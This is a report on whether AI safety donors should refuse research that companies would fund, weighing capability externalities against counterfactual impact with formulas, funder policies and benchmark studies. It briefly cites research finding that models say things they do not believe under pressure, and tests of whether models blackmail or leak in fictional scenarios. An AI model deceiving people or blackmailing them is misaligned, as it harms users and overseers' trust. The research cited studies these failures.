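# Commercial demand as a guide to funding AI safety research: capability externality and counterfactual impact

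## What is the rule against funding safety work that companies would pay for?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act against the intentions of those who build and run them. Some of the donors who fund this research follow a rule of thumb that safety work should not get a grant if AI companies would pay for it themselves. The rule has no settled name. This report calls it "the demand rule" because it depends on commercial demand, meaning the willingness of AI companies or their customers to pay for a piece of research or its product.

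A hypothetical university team asks a charitable foundation for £150,000 to develop a way for AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf, in this case buying and selling for different firms) to tell when another agent is cheating them. This is reasonable safety research, because agents that swindle one another at scale could do real damage. But retailers, payment companies and the AI companies that sell them the agents would all want the method. A foundation that follows the demand rule would therefore turn the team down and give the money to someone whose work has no buyer, such as a mathematician developing a theory of how groups of agents come to collude.

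### Who pays for safety research

Some safety research is close to product engineering, such as training a chatbot not to insult its users or testing whether a new model could help somebody build a weapon. Other work is closer to pure science. Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a model produce its answers, and alignment theorists (who study how to get an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend) prove results about systems that do not exist yet.

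AI companies employ their own safety researchers and also fund outside work, sometimes jointly with charities and governments, so company money is already hard to separate from other money. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which began in October 2023 with more than $10 million, is funded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charitable foundations. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Its backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

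The largest private donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of eleven funders, ranks the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy second, with an expected $350 million. At the low end, it lists the Long-Term Future Fund, which specializes in small grants to individuals and new projects, at about $3 million.

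A donor with $3 million has to choose between proposals, and so does a donor with a billion. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, to leave room for its most important bets, and it names staff time as the main limit on what it can do. Every grant therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same money. In the example, if the foundation funds the cheating detector, the mathematician does not write the theory of collusion. If a payment company would have funded the detector within a few months, the foundation has given up the theory and gained very little. So a donor asks what others will fund before asking how good a proposal is, or at least asks both together.

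### Harm and waste

Donors and researchers give two reasons for refusing work that companies want.

One reason for the rule is that the work may do harm. Economists use "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in a transaction. A capability externality is the speed-up in general AI capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. For example, an agent that can detect cheating needs a good grasp of what other agents know and want, which also makes it better placed to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems and people, raises this problem on its website. It says that understanding others can help with deception and manipulation as well as cooperation, and that the ability to make binding commitments can be used for threats as well as promises. The foundation therefore looks for "differential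 progress", research that advances the cooperative abilities more than the ones open to abuse. It adds that a mismatch between an AI system's goals and people's goals becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more generally intelligent, which is the usual reason for counting faster capabilities as a harm.

By this reasoning, commercial demand is a warning sign, because companies pay for what makes their products more useful, and a more useful product is often a more capable one.

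Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund publicly took seriously the danger that safety funding advances capabilities. A prospective donor had held back several hundred thousand dollars, suspecting that this happens in practice. One manager, speaking personally, would not promise that donations to the fund did more good than harm, and said the most obvious way for a grant to backfire was by advancing capabilities. Among technical safety work, that manager was most suspicious of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. A second manager was less worried about side effects in general. This manager thought that most of the safety community's capability gains came from people who had set out to improve capabilities, and that research aimed at a goal achieves perhaps ten times as much towards it as research that only touches on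 it. The second manager made an exception for applied RLHF, and blamed the people who had used it to make language models commercially viable. Neither manager turned the concern into a rule about what companies would pay for.

The second reason for refusing is waste, because the grant does no damage but pays for work that would have been done anyway. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. It depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the same work, and how soon. The Cooperative AI Foundation also has a criterion for this, "neglectedness", under which it considers whether work is likely to be done anyway. Its example is several research groups knowingly racing to solve the same problem. Whichever group a donor backs, the answer will probably arrive at about the same time. Academics may see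 such a race as a sign that the problem matters, but it gives the donor a reason to fund something else.

On the internet forums where much of this field's debate happens, people who give the waste reason usually contrast empirical with theoretical work. They argue that only a handful of firms can build a large commercial language model, and that a firm which finds a way to stop its model producing racist text keeps most of the benefit, so it has good reason to fund the research itself. A theorem about agents in general, by contrast, applies to many kinds of system, and once it is published anyone can use it and no firm can charge for it. Economists call such things public goods and expect markets to supply too few of them. If so, a grant for experiments on current models adds less to the total stock of safety research than a grant for theory does. But this argument assumes that experiments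 on current models mostly yield results that one firm can keep to itself, and plenty of empirical work is published for anyone to use.

A harsher version of the argument holds that funding a safety technique changes little whether or not the technique is commercially useful. Companies will find and adopt it without help if it also makes models more useful, and will otherwise ignore it unless there is a strong case that it reduces risk. The researcher who proposed this argument, with low confidence, partly withdrew it after a colleague objected that some techniques look bad on a first attempt and work well only after long, painstaking development, so a company in a hurry might never get that far. The post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026) goes further and estimates that commercially motivated safety work inside AI companies has roughly zero impact.

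Harm and waste are different objections, but people mix them up because an ordinary grant decision doesn't require anyone to distinguish them. An officer who fears that the cheating detector will make agents more capable will refuse the grant, and so will an officer who expects a payment company to build it anyway. Both will cite companies' demand for the detector as evidence. A committee can therefore agree to refuse the grant without its members finding out that they disagree about the reason.

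### What funders have put in writing

No funder appears to have published the demand rule in the unqualified form given above. It is mostly an informal habit of judgement, and the closest written versions concern only waste.

The closest thing to such a rule is in the Cooperative AI Foundation's guidance to applicants in *Research Grants 2025* (2025). In answer to a question about how neglected a project must be, the foundation says it wants to avoid funding work that would be likely to happen soon without its support, though it concedes that this is often hard to judge. As an example, it says it is unlikely to fund research that aims at commercially valuable results or patents, "as this type of research can typically attract other funding". £150,000 is close to the foundation's median grant, but the invented team with the cheating detector would probably be turned down on this ground. Since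 the foundation says only that such funding is "unlikely", a good applicant might still get it. The foundation also doesn't suggest that commercially valuable work is dangerous. It deals with dangerous capabilities separately, under differential progress, and does not use commercial value as a test for them.

A joint call for proposals in 2026 made the same idea a selection criterion. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offered grants of up to $1 million from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which ran the call, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency. Under "philanthropic fit", reviewers consider whether there is "a clear market, coordination, or incentive failure" that makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. This is stricter than the 2025 guidance in one respect, because it favours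 applicants who can give a reason why the market would fail, while the earlier guidance only discouraged those with an obviously saleable product. Reviewers weigh this criterion alongside several others.

Google DeepMind is one of the sponsors, so an AI company is helping to pay for research selected partly because commercial interests are unlikely to support it. The phrase "work that companies would pay for" is therefore imprecise. A company may pay for research because the result will earn money, or it may contribute to a common fund for reasons of reputation or conviction. Only the first is commercial demand in the sense the rule intends.

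The criterion is far from standard. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences also ran a larger call, for a programme on the science of trustworthy AI, with grants of up to $5 million or more. It listed nearly the same selection criteria as the joint call (fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team and the budget) but left out "philanthropic fit". Under the published criteria, a project would lose no marks for having eager corporate buyers.

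The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, gives a general account of why company money is not enough. In *The case for independent AI safety funding*, which dates from soon after the companies announced their joint fund in 2023, it argues that companies have an incentive to prefer solutions that improve their own finances, and that they focus their research where their strengths lie. It identifies those strengths as the oversight of current large models, tests for dangerous capabilities and certain forms of interpretability. According to the fund, companies largely neglected interpretability on small models, robustness against deliberate attack, and alignment theory.

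That is a case for filling gaps, not for banning grants to work outside them. A ban would also be awkward to apply. Interpretability appears on both sides of the list, so a funder would have to judge commercial demand project by project rather than exclude whole fields. A lack of demand also may not last. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund notes that companies later adopted some of the methods that academics and nonprofits had explored first. At its launch, the fund listed "marginal impact and room for more funding" among the factors behind its grants, which allows for the waste argument without mentioning companies.

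The Long-Term Future Fund made a similar case for itself. *A qualitative case for LTFF* lists among its functions supporting early-stage researchers outside the major AI companies and providing an independent voice to balance those companies' influence. But the fund's borderline decisions give little sign that it applied a rule about commercial demand. *The grant decision boundary* describes nine lightly fictionalised applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, from $6,000 for weekend work on interpretability to $175,000 for three years of doctoral research, and none of the descriptions mentions commercial demand as a consideration. This is weak evidence, because they do not reveal which applications succeeded or why. The fund's managers announced in 2026, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, that they were winding it up. Some of them are continuing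 part-time at the ARM Fund and at a new grantmaking platform, Lightcone Commons.

The rule is even harder to find among the largest donors. Coefficient Giving describes its goal as progress on the "most important and neglected problems", but governments and universities can neglect a problem too, not only companies. Its 2025 call for proposals, issued as Open Philanthropy, marked favoured topics with a star and those that faced a high bar with a dagger. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives short statements of purpose for its eleven funders, and these do not mention commercial demand as a reason to refuse funding. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a public programme, advertises venture capital to researchers alongside grants and computing time. This capital comes from private funders and is meant to speed up commercial solutions to alignment, so having a paying customer counts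 in a project's favour for that part of the offer.

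## How does causing harm differ from making no difference?

One grant officer would refuse to fund the cheating detector for fear of harm, and the other for fear of waste. To find out how much they disagree, they would have to state what the grant changes on a scale they both accept, which a short formula makes possible. The formula is this report's own illustration. No funder appears to use it, and all the numbers used in it here are invented.

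### A formula for one grant

In the first case, nobody else would ever do the research. It produces a safety gain, S, but also speeds up AI capabilities, which does some harm, H. The funder also bears an opportunity cost, K, which is the value of the mathematician's theory of collusion. All three use the same scale, so a point of harm cancels a point of safety. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the argument depends more on how they relate to each other than on their size.

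In practice, somebody else might do the work. *Additionality* (Breitenfellner and Gohm, 2025) gives an extreme example from environmental investment, in which a company would have built its wind turbines without the investors' money. Usually, only part of the effect would have happened anyway. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), written for British officials who assess housing and regeneration schemes, describes a scheme that provides 200 training places, 25% of which would have existed anyway. The scheme therefore adds 150 places, and its additional share, the fraction of an effect that would not have occurred without the money, is 0.75. Under the guide, officials should count negative effects as well as positive ones when they work out what a scheme has added.

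A grant for safety research needs two such shares. Call the additional share of the safety gain a_S and the additional share of the harm from faster capabilities a_C. If a_S is 0.75, others would have supplied a quarter of the safety gain without the grant, and the funder can take credit only for the rest. The harm works the same way, which gives:

Net value = a_S·S − a_C·H − K

K is not multiplied by a share because the funder has spent the money regardless of what companies would have done. But K itself depends on what others would have funded. If a university would have paid for the theory of collusion anyway, the funder gives up very little by not paying for it, so K is small.

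"Additional" also covers more than it seems to. Under the official definition that the Homes and Communities Agency quotes, an activity is additional if the scheme makes it happen earlier or on a larger scale, and the agency adds better quality. A detector is therefore still partly additional if a company would otherwise have built a worse one two years later. Both shares will seldom be exactly zero, but estimating the value of an earlier arrival requires a model of how capabilities grow.

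### When the same thing would have happened anyway

In the simplest case, a payment company would have built exactly the same detector, with the same benefits and the same side effects. The two shares are then equal, and with a single share, a, the formula becomes:

Net value = a(S − H) − K

Suppose the safety gain S is 10, the harm H is 6 and the value of the best alternative K is 2. If nobody else would have done the work, a is 1 and the grant's net value is 10 − 6 − 2, or +2, so it is worth making despite its serious side effects. If companies would have produced 80% of both the gain and the harm anyway, a is 0.2. The gain attributable to the grant then falls from 10 to 2, and the harm from 6 to 1.2. The grant still does more good than harm, by 0.8, but the best alternative was worth 2, so its net value is −1.2.

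The second grant fails because K stayed at 2 while everything else shrank, even though it does only a fifth of the first grant's damage. Replaceability reduces the benefit and the harm in the same proportion, so it can't turn a harmful project into a beneficial one, or the reverse. It can only make the difference between benefit and harm too small to justify the money.

*The Green Book* (updated in 2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, asks officials to calculate "switching values", which show how far an assumption would have to change before an option stopped being good value. Here the switching value for a is K/(S − H) = 2/4 = 0.5. If companies would have done more than half of the work anyway, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

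A harmful project might have S at 6 and H at 10. If nobody else would do it, the grant is worth −6. At a = 0.2 it is worth −2.8, and at a = 0 it is worth −2, which is just the wasted money. So adding that companies would do the project anyway weakens the objection that funding it causes harm, and supports the objection that the grant is wasteful. If the grant changes nothing, it can't speed anything up, so only the objection about waste remains.

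Philosophers have done the same calculation for jobs instead of grants. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where her replacement would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. He then applies the same subtraction to harm. An engineer at a petrochemical company makes other people worse off only if more carbon dioxide enters the air with her in the job than with her replacement.

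In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours apologised for having once presented replaceability too simply, which had led to two mistakes. Some people ignored the harm a job would do because someone else would take it, while others turned away from valuable jobs for the same reason. The charity pointed out that replaceability shows that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not by how much. If the share is 50%, half of a large benefit or harm is still large. A funder who says that a project can't hurt because companies want it anyway is making the first mistake, unless a is close to zero.

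Critics of RLHF have sometimes combined the two objections into a dilemma. In one online exchange, a critic told a researcher who had worked on the method that if others would have developed it anyway, the work had made no difference, and if they would not, it had done net harm by advancing capabilities. These are the cases a = 0 and a = 1 in the formula. The second case does not imply net harm, because at a = 1 the safety gain counts in full as well as the harm. In the first example above, the net effect was +2. The researcher similarly replied that an acceleration has to be weighed against the benefits. He also rejected the idea that work is neutral if others would have got there eventually, since in most of science the main effect of doing something is that it happens sooner.

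The formula counts only outcomes, which some people think is too narrow. 80,000 Hours observes that most moral theories that forbid certain acts regardless of their results would condemn shooting a man just before a hitman does, although he dies either way. A funder who holds such a view about AI capabilities could subtract a fixed amount for taking part, regardless of whether someone else would have done the work. That would be a coherent reason to refuse replaceable work, but donors usually give a different one: that the grant would make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

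The comparison with the hitman also seems strained. MacAskill's engineer contributes to a harm that affects everybody slightly, and MacAskill denies that her share of it counts against taking the job if her replacement would emit as much. Speeding up AI seems closer to her case than to the hitman's, since the risk has no particular victim. Being seen to pay for capabilities might still damage a safety funder's reputation or encourage other funders to do the same, and 80,000 Hours lists such effects among the reasons against taking harmful jobs. Those effects come from the funder's own act, so they are additional even when the research would have happened anyway.

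### When companies would have done only part of it

So far we have assumed that the company would do the same work as the grantee. Usually it would do something similar, and the parts it leaves out may differ systematically from the parts it does.

Suppose the payment company would have built a detector for its own transactions without the grant. It would need most of the same capability, a model of what other agents know and want. It wouldn't need to test whether agents cheat people outside the transaction, or whether the detector still works when agents try to evade it. The world would therefore have got 90% of the acceleration but only 40% of the safety gain without the grant, so a_C is 0.1 and a_S is 0.6. With S at 10, H at 6 and K at 2 as before, the grant is worth 6 − 0.6 − 2, or +3.4.

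That is better than the +2 for the same project when nobody else would do it, because the company would have caused most of the acceleration anyway. The grant therefore pays for neglected safety work with few additional side effects. Even the bad project from before, with S at 6 and H at 10, comes out at +0.6 with these shares. Replaceability can reverse the balance of good and harm only when it applies unequally to the two.

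People in the field already make this distinction informally. One commenter on the RLHF debate tentatively suggested leaving RLHF to capabilities researchers, who needed it for their products anyway. Safety researchers could then study the problems it would not solve, such as a model that learns to win approval instead of doing what people want. According to *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, its estimate of roughly zero impact applies much less to work that helps prevent an existential catastrophe but does little to protect a company's business. Such work has a high a_S in the formula.

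The capability share, a_C, can also be larger than the safety share, a_S. Suppose the project is the same, with S at 10 and H at 6, but companies were already about to do nearly all of the safety work and less than half of the capability work. If a_S is 0.1 and a_C is 0.6, the grant is worth 1 − 3.6 − 2, or −4.6. Before counting K, a project does net harm whenever a_C divided by a_S is greater than S divided by H, which is about 1.7 here. For example, a company might have made its own product safe with a crude filter, while the grant pays for a general method that achieves the same safety and also makes agents much better negotiators.

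Open publication can shift the shares in either direction. A leading company that developed the detector might keep it private, whereas a grantee would publish it and give lagging companies access. If those companies were running unsafe agents, much of the safety gain is additional even though the leader needed no help. But they may also learn from the same paper how to build more capable agents, which raises a_C. A funder has to ask what the lagging companies were missing. If they already had capable agents and lacked only the means to police them, publication is a good reason to make the grant.

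A disagreement about side effects is therefore often about a_C, how much of an effect to attribute to a decision, even when it sounds like one about H, the size of the effect. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a forum post, one participant estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The reply conceded that releasing ChatGPT might have been a very destructive decision, but objected to counting the $10 billion as counterfactual, because people were bound to discover how good language models had become, probably by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

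Because so much depends on the shares, it would be a mistake to apply one percentage to everything. The Homes and Communities Agency accepts a flat proportion in some cases, but it prefers officials to work out specifically what would happen without the scheme, and it allows that indirect effects may need their own proportions. For the cheating detector, the funder would work out which company would build it and when, what the company would leave out, and whether anyone else would see the result. This takes more work than asking whether there is demand, but it gives the funder information about both shares.

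Even a careful account tends to leave out later effects. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) criticises the "Simple Analysis" for comparing a person only with a single replacement, when each replacement leaves a gap of their own and sets off a chain. A grant can set off a similar chain within a company. Engineers who no longer need to build a detector will build something else, and if that is a more capable agent, the formula should include the harm too. This possibility comes under crowding out.

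### Four kinds of grant

The table sorts grants by the officers' two concerns. For simplicity, each project has a safety gain of 10 and an opportunity cost of 2, and the same share applies to benefit and harm. H is 1 for low externality and 12 for high externality. The share is 0.9 for low replaceability and 0.1 for high replaceability.

| | Low replaceability: others would not do it soon | High replaceability: companies would do it anyway |
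|---|---|---|
| **Low externality** | Value +6.1. Fund it. The project lacks only money. | Value −1.1. Decline, because the grant is wasteful but harmless. Spend the money elsewhere, or pay only for the part companies would leave out. |
| **High externality** | Value −3.8. Decline, because the grant would cause real harm. Reconsider if a narrower design or restricted publication brings H well below S. | Value −2.2. Decline, mainly because of waste. Refusing prevents little harm, so anyone who wants to slow the work has to influence the companies. |

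Both grants in the right-hand column fail for nearly the same reason. A funder that is sure companies would do the same work can refuse them without knowing whether the work speeds up capabilities. This is probably why the demand rule feels safe to people who disagree about its purpose.

The most damaging grant is at the bottom left, where nobody else was going to do the work, so the funder's decision determines whether the harm occurs. A rule based only on commercial demand would let this project through because it has no buyers. A funder who mainly fears acceleration should therefore look hardest at projects that companies don't want, at least where there is some reason to think they would advance capabilities.

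Commercial demand and capability externality don't always rise and fall together in real fields. In a 2022 post in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Dan Hendrycks and a co-author gave areas of safety research one to three dots for neglectedness and discussed their effect on capabilities separately. Transparency, which includes interpretability, got one dot. It had a large community and ample funding, partly because the opacity of neural networks limits the revenue from using them in fields such as medicine. Yet Hendrycks and his co-author judged that transparency research was having no impact on capabilities, which would put it at the top right of the table.

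The post gave automated moral philosophy, which aims to build AI systems that can do original work in ethics, all three dots because nobody was working on it. But it warned that poorly directed research could advance capabilities a great deal, because a system that reasons well about ethics might reason well about anything. That version of the project belongs at the bottom left. These are the judgements of two people in 2022 and may no longer hold, but a funder guided only by demand would have misjudged the risk of harm in both fields.

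### One fact, two bad marks

Many funding committees have reviewers score each proposal on several criteria and add up the scores. If the criteria include both "capability externality" and "neglectedness", evidence of commercial demand can lower a proposal's total twice.

Suppose reviewers score projects out of ten, with higher always better, and the cheating detector starts with 9 for safety, 8 for low externality and 8 for neglectedness, a total of 25. The theory of collusion totals 19. The reviewers then learn that a payment company wants the detector. They cut its neglectedness score to 3 because they expect the company to build it, and its total falls to 20, which still wins. But they also cut its low-externality score to 4, reasoning that companies pay for capabilities, and the detector loses with 16. Both cuts rest on the company's interest, and nobody has examined how the method would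 affect an agent's abilities.

*Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual from 2009, warns that effects counted more than once are likely to get too much weight in the final decision. But it also says that removing one of the overlapping criteria isn't always right. A drug company, for example, may score new compounds for both commercial value and unmet medical need, even though a serious and widespread disease will raise both scores. The manual's test is to imagine two compounds that cost the same, earn the same and differ only in the medical need they meet. If the company would still prefer the one that meets the greater need, the two criteria measure different things it values.

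Externality and neglectedness pass this test. Given two projects that companies want equally, any safety funder would prefer the one that speeds up capabilities less, so both criteria can stay on the scorecard. Newer guidance from the UK government, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), similarly tells officials not to drop criteria merely because their scores correlate, unless one clearly causes the other. The reviewers' mistake was to take evidence that a company would build the detector and count it again as a measurement of the detector's side effects. A reviewer can check for this by asking what externality score the project would get if nobody knew who wanted to buy it. If the score would still be 8, the reviewers cut it to 4 because of demand alone.

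Even if demand is some evidence of both an externality and replaceability, cutting both marks and adding the penalties would be wrong, because replaceability makes an externality matter less. In the formula, suppose S is 10, K is 2, and news of the company's interest raises the estimate of H from 3 to 6. If a is 1, this lowers the value of the grant by 3 points. If the same news also leads the funder to think a is only 0.2, the higher estimate of H lowers the value by just 0.6. On the scorecard, the cut from 8 to 4 takes off four marks in either case.

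According to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), adding up weighted scores is valid only if people can trade one criterion off against another without knowing how the option does on a third. The guide's warning sign is a participant who won't give a judgement because "it depends" on another criterion. A reviewer asked how bad it is that the detector makes agents more capable would be right to say that it depends on whether a company was about to make them more capable anyway, but the scorecard has no place to record that answer.

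When two criteria depend on each other like this, *Multi-criteria analysis* suggests merging them or setting a minimum standard that every option must meet. A safety funder could merge them by replacing the externality mark with one for additional harm, a_C·H, and the safety and neglectedness marks with one for additional safety, a_S·S. Demand would then affect each mark only through what companies would have done without the funding. A funder worried about very large harms could also set a ceiling and reject any project above it, however great the benefit. The ceiling should apply to a_C·H, because a ceiling on H alone would exclude projects whose side effects companies were about to produce anyway.

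## Does commercial demand show that research speeds up AI capabilities?

The reviewers cut the cheating detector's externality score from 8 to 4 only because a payment company wanted the detector, but they may still have been right. If companies mostly pay for research that makes models more capable, then a buyer is evidence of a large H (the harm from faster capabilities), and a funder with no time to examine the method could reasonably rely on that evidence. How much to rely on it depends on how a sale leads to faster progress, and on whether the research that companies want raises capabilities more than the research they ignore.

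### How a sale could lead to faster progress

In the most direct case, the research makes a model better at its tasks, and customers pay for the same improvement that the safety funder fears. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the example of training language models on users' preferences about summaries, answers and computer code. Users prefer smarter models, so a company that trains on these preferences can make its model more intelligent in general.

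Other research makes a product easier to sell without making the model smarter. For example, a filter might stop a shop's chatbot from insulting customers. The company selling the chatbot then earns more, investors may offer it more money, and it spends some of the money on computing power for research.

Safety work can also let companies use AI where mistakes have serious consequences. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that alignment problems may hold back capabilities, because nobody can make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system, whether for automated research or for deployment. Automated research is the more worrying use, because an AI company that comes to trust its own agents with experiments gets its next model sooner, while a hospital that comes to trust an AI system becomes a paying customer.

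Developers may also learn how training works from research. Someone who finds out which computations let a model recall an earlier sentence might see how to design a model that recalls it better. A company could profit from such a finding but may not know it wants the research until the result is out.

Better task performance and a better understanding of training raise capabilities directly. Revenue does so only after the company has turned money into computing power and computing power into research results, and much of the effect can be lost on the way. The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives an idea of how much. It divides computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research, and sets the pace of progress as follows:

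Pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the total computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is when the best available model has capability F. The calibration sets ε at one half, so quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace. If a popular safety feature earned a company enough to expand its computing power by 10%, with the shares unchanged, its research would go about 5% faster. A discovery that made research 10% more productive would speed it up by the full 10%. Serving new customers also takes computing power that is then unavailable for research. The model's baseline gives 50% of computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

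The value of one half is an assumption, and a product's effects can extend beyond one company's sales. A product that prompts investment across the industry, as some people think ChatGPT did, could matter far more. But the calculation is a good reason to distinguish a gain in revenue from a gain in general capabilities, by which Hendrycks and Mazeika mean such things as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Commercial demand is evidence of revenue, and researchers can test models to check whether it is also evidence of general capabilities.

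### Measuring the side effect

Hendrycks and Mazeika, who also use the term "capabilities externalities", imagine a researcher trying to beat an existing model's score on a safety test. The researcher could build a model that scores better on safety but is otherwise no more capable, or one that scores better on safety and is also more capable. The second model has the externality. They say only that its effect on overall safety is less clear, since a more intelligent system can avoid some accidents and cause others.

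They therefore recommend that safety researchers report how every new method affects both its safety goal and a measure that goes with general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve detection without substantially improving accuracy. Researchers can make both measurements without knowing who would buy the result.

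Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, took a broader approach and compared whole areas of safety research. They gave 26 chat models of the time, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, a capability score based on twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was an average weighted towards the tests that best separated strong models from weak ones (technically, the first principal component of the results, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models). They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

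| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round a model's safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
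| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability. With such benchmarks, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, an abuse they called "safetywashing".

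The study measured whether more capable models do better on safety tests. A capability externality is the reverse, an effect of safety research on capabilities, so a field's place in the top rows of the table doesn't by itself show that funding it speeds up capabilities. The two are connected when researchers treat a benchmark as a target. If the easiest way to raise a score is to make the model smarter, people with grants to raise the score will probably do that. But a high correlation also suggests that the problem will shrink by itself as companies build better models. Ren and colleagues give this as their main reason for working on something else, so their advice is at least as much about avoiding waste as about preventing harm.

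The correlations may not even be causal. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that introduced the study, a reader pointed out that the more capable models were often newer and that their developers had probably applied more safety research to them. That alone could produce a positive correlation. If companies began to remove knowledge of weapons from their best models, the strongly negative figures in the bottom row could also turn positive, although this would not make any model smarter. A co-author of the study agreed that the correlations should not be read as causal, but defended them as a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models improve.

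The choice of metric can also decide the result. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, but only 0.20 between accuracy and root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a model's score can improve even if its calibration doesn't. A committee could therefore classify the same calibration project as capability research or safety research, depending on which metric the applicants reported.

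Later studies have mostly found a weaker link, especially where they test what a model does instead of what it knows. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy by asking models neutral questions to establish what they believed, then pressuring them to say something else. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy but at −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers.

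More recent models show a similar pattern. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on applying human rights to people's actual circumstances, scores capability and harm avoidance separately. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on harm avoidance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack, or misbehaved more even when not attacked.

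But these figures can change a great deal depending on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, and at −0.44 with refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When newer models were added, for a total of 40, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, but the estimates were too uncertain to show whether the relation had really changed. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across eighteen. A funder should be wary of ruling out a field because of a correlation across a dozen models.

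A better way to judge a particular project would be to test its method directly, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) comes close to such a test. It examines fixes for ten alignment failures and checks that models keep their abilities in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. The check was meant to catch losses, but it would also reveal gains. The paper warns that its methods may harm abilities it did not measure, and gains in those abilities could also go unnoticed.

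To test the cheating detector, the university team could train two copies of an agent, one with the method and one without, and compare how well they bargain, plan and persuade. If the first copy catches more cheats but bargains no better, direct capability gains were not a good reason for the reviewers to lower the score from 8. The test would not measure any acceleration through revenue or through ideas that other developers might take from the published paper.

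### A public programme that did not ask about demand

One large programme tried to screen out capability research without using commercial demand as a test. In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) joined Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures Foundation in offering $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered up to $1.5 million per project. NSF later announced awards worth $10.9 million.

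The call ruled out proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on standard tasks. Suppose one team proposes making a diagnostic system safer by improving its accuracy, and another proposes having it warn doctors when a patient is unlike anyone in its training data. Only the second proposal would be eligible, although hospitals might gladly pay for both. The call was for methods that apply to state-of-the-art systems, with attention to whether people can deploy them, and it mentioned several fields with obvious customers, such as medicine and finance.

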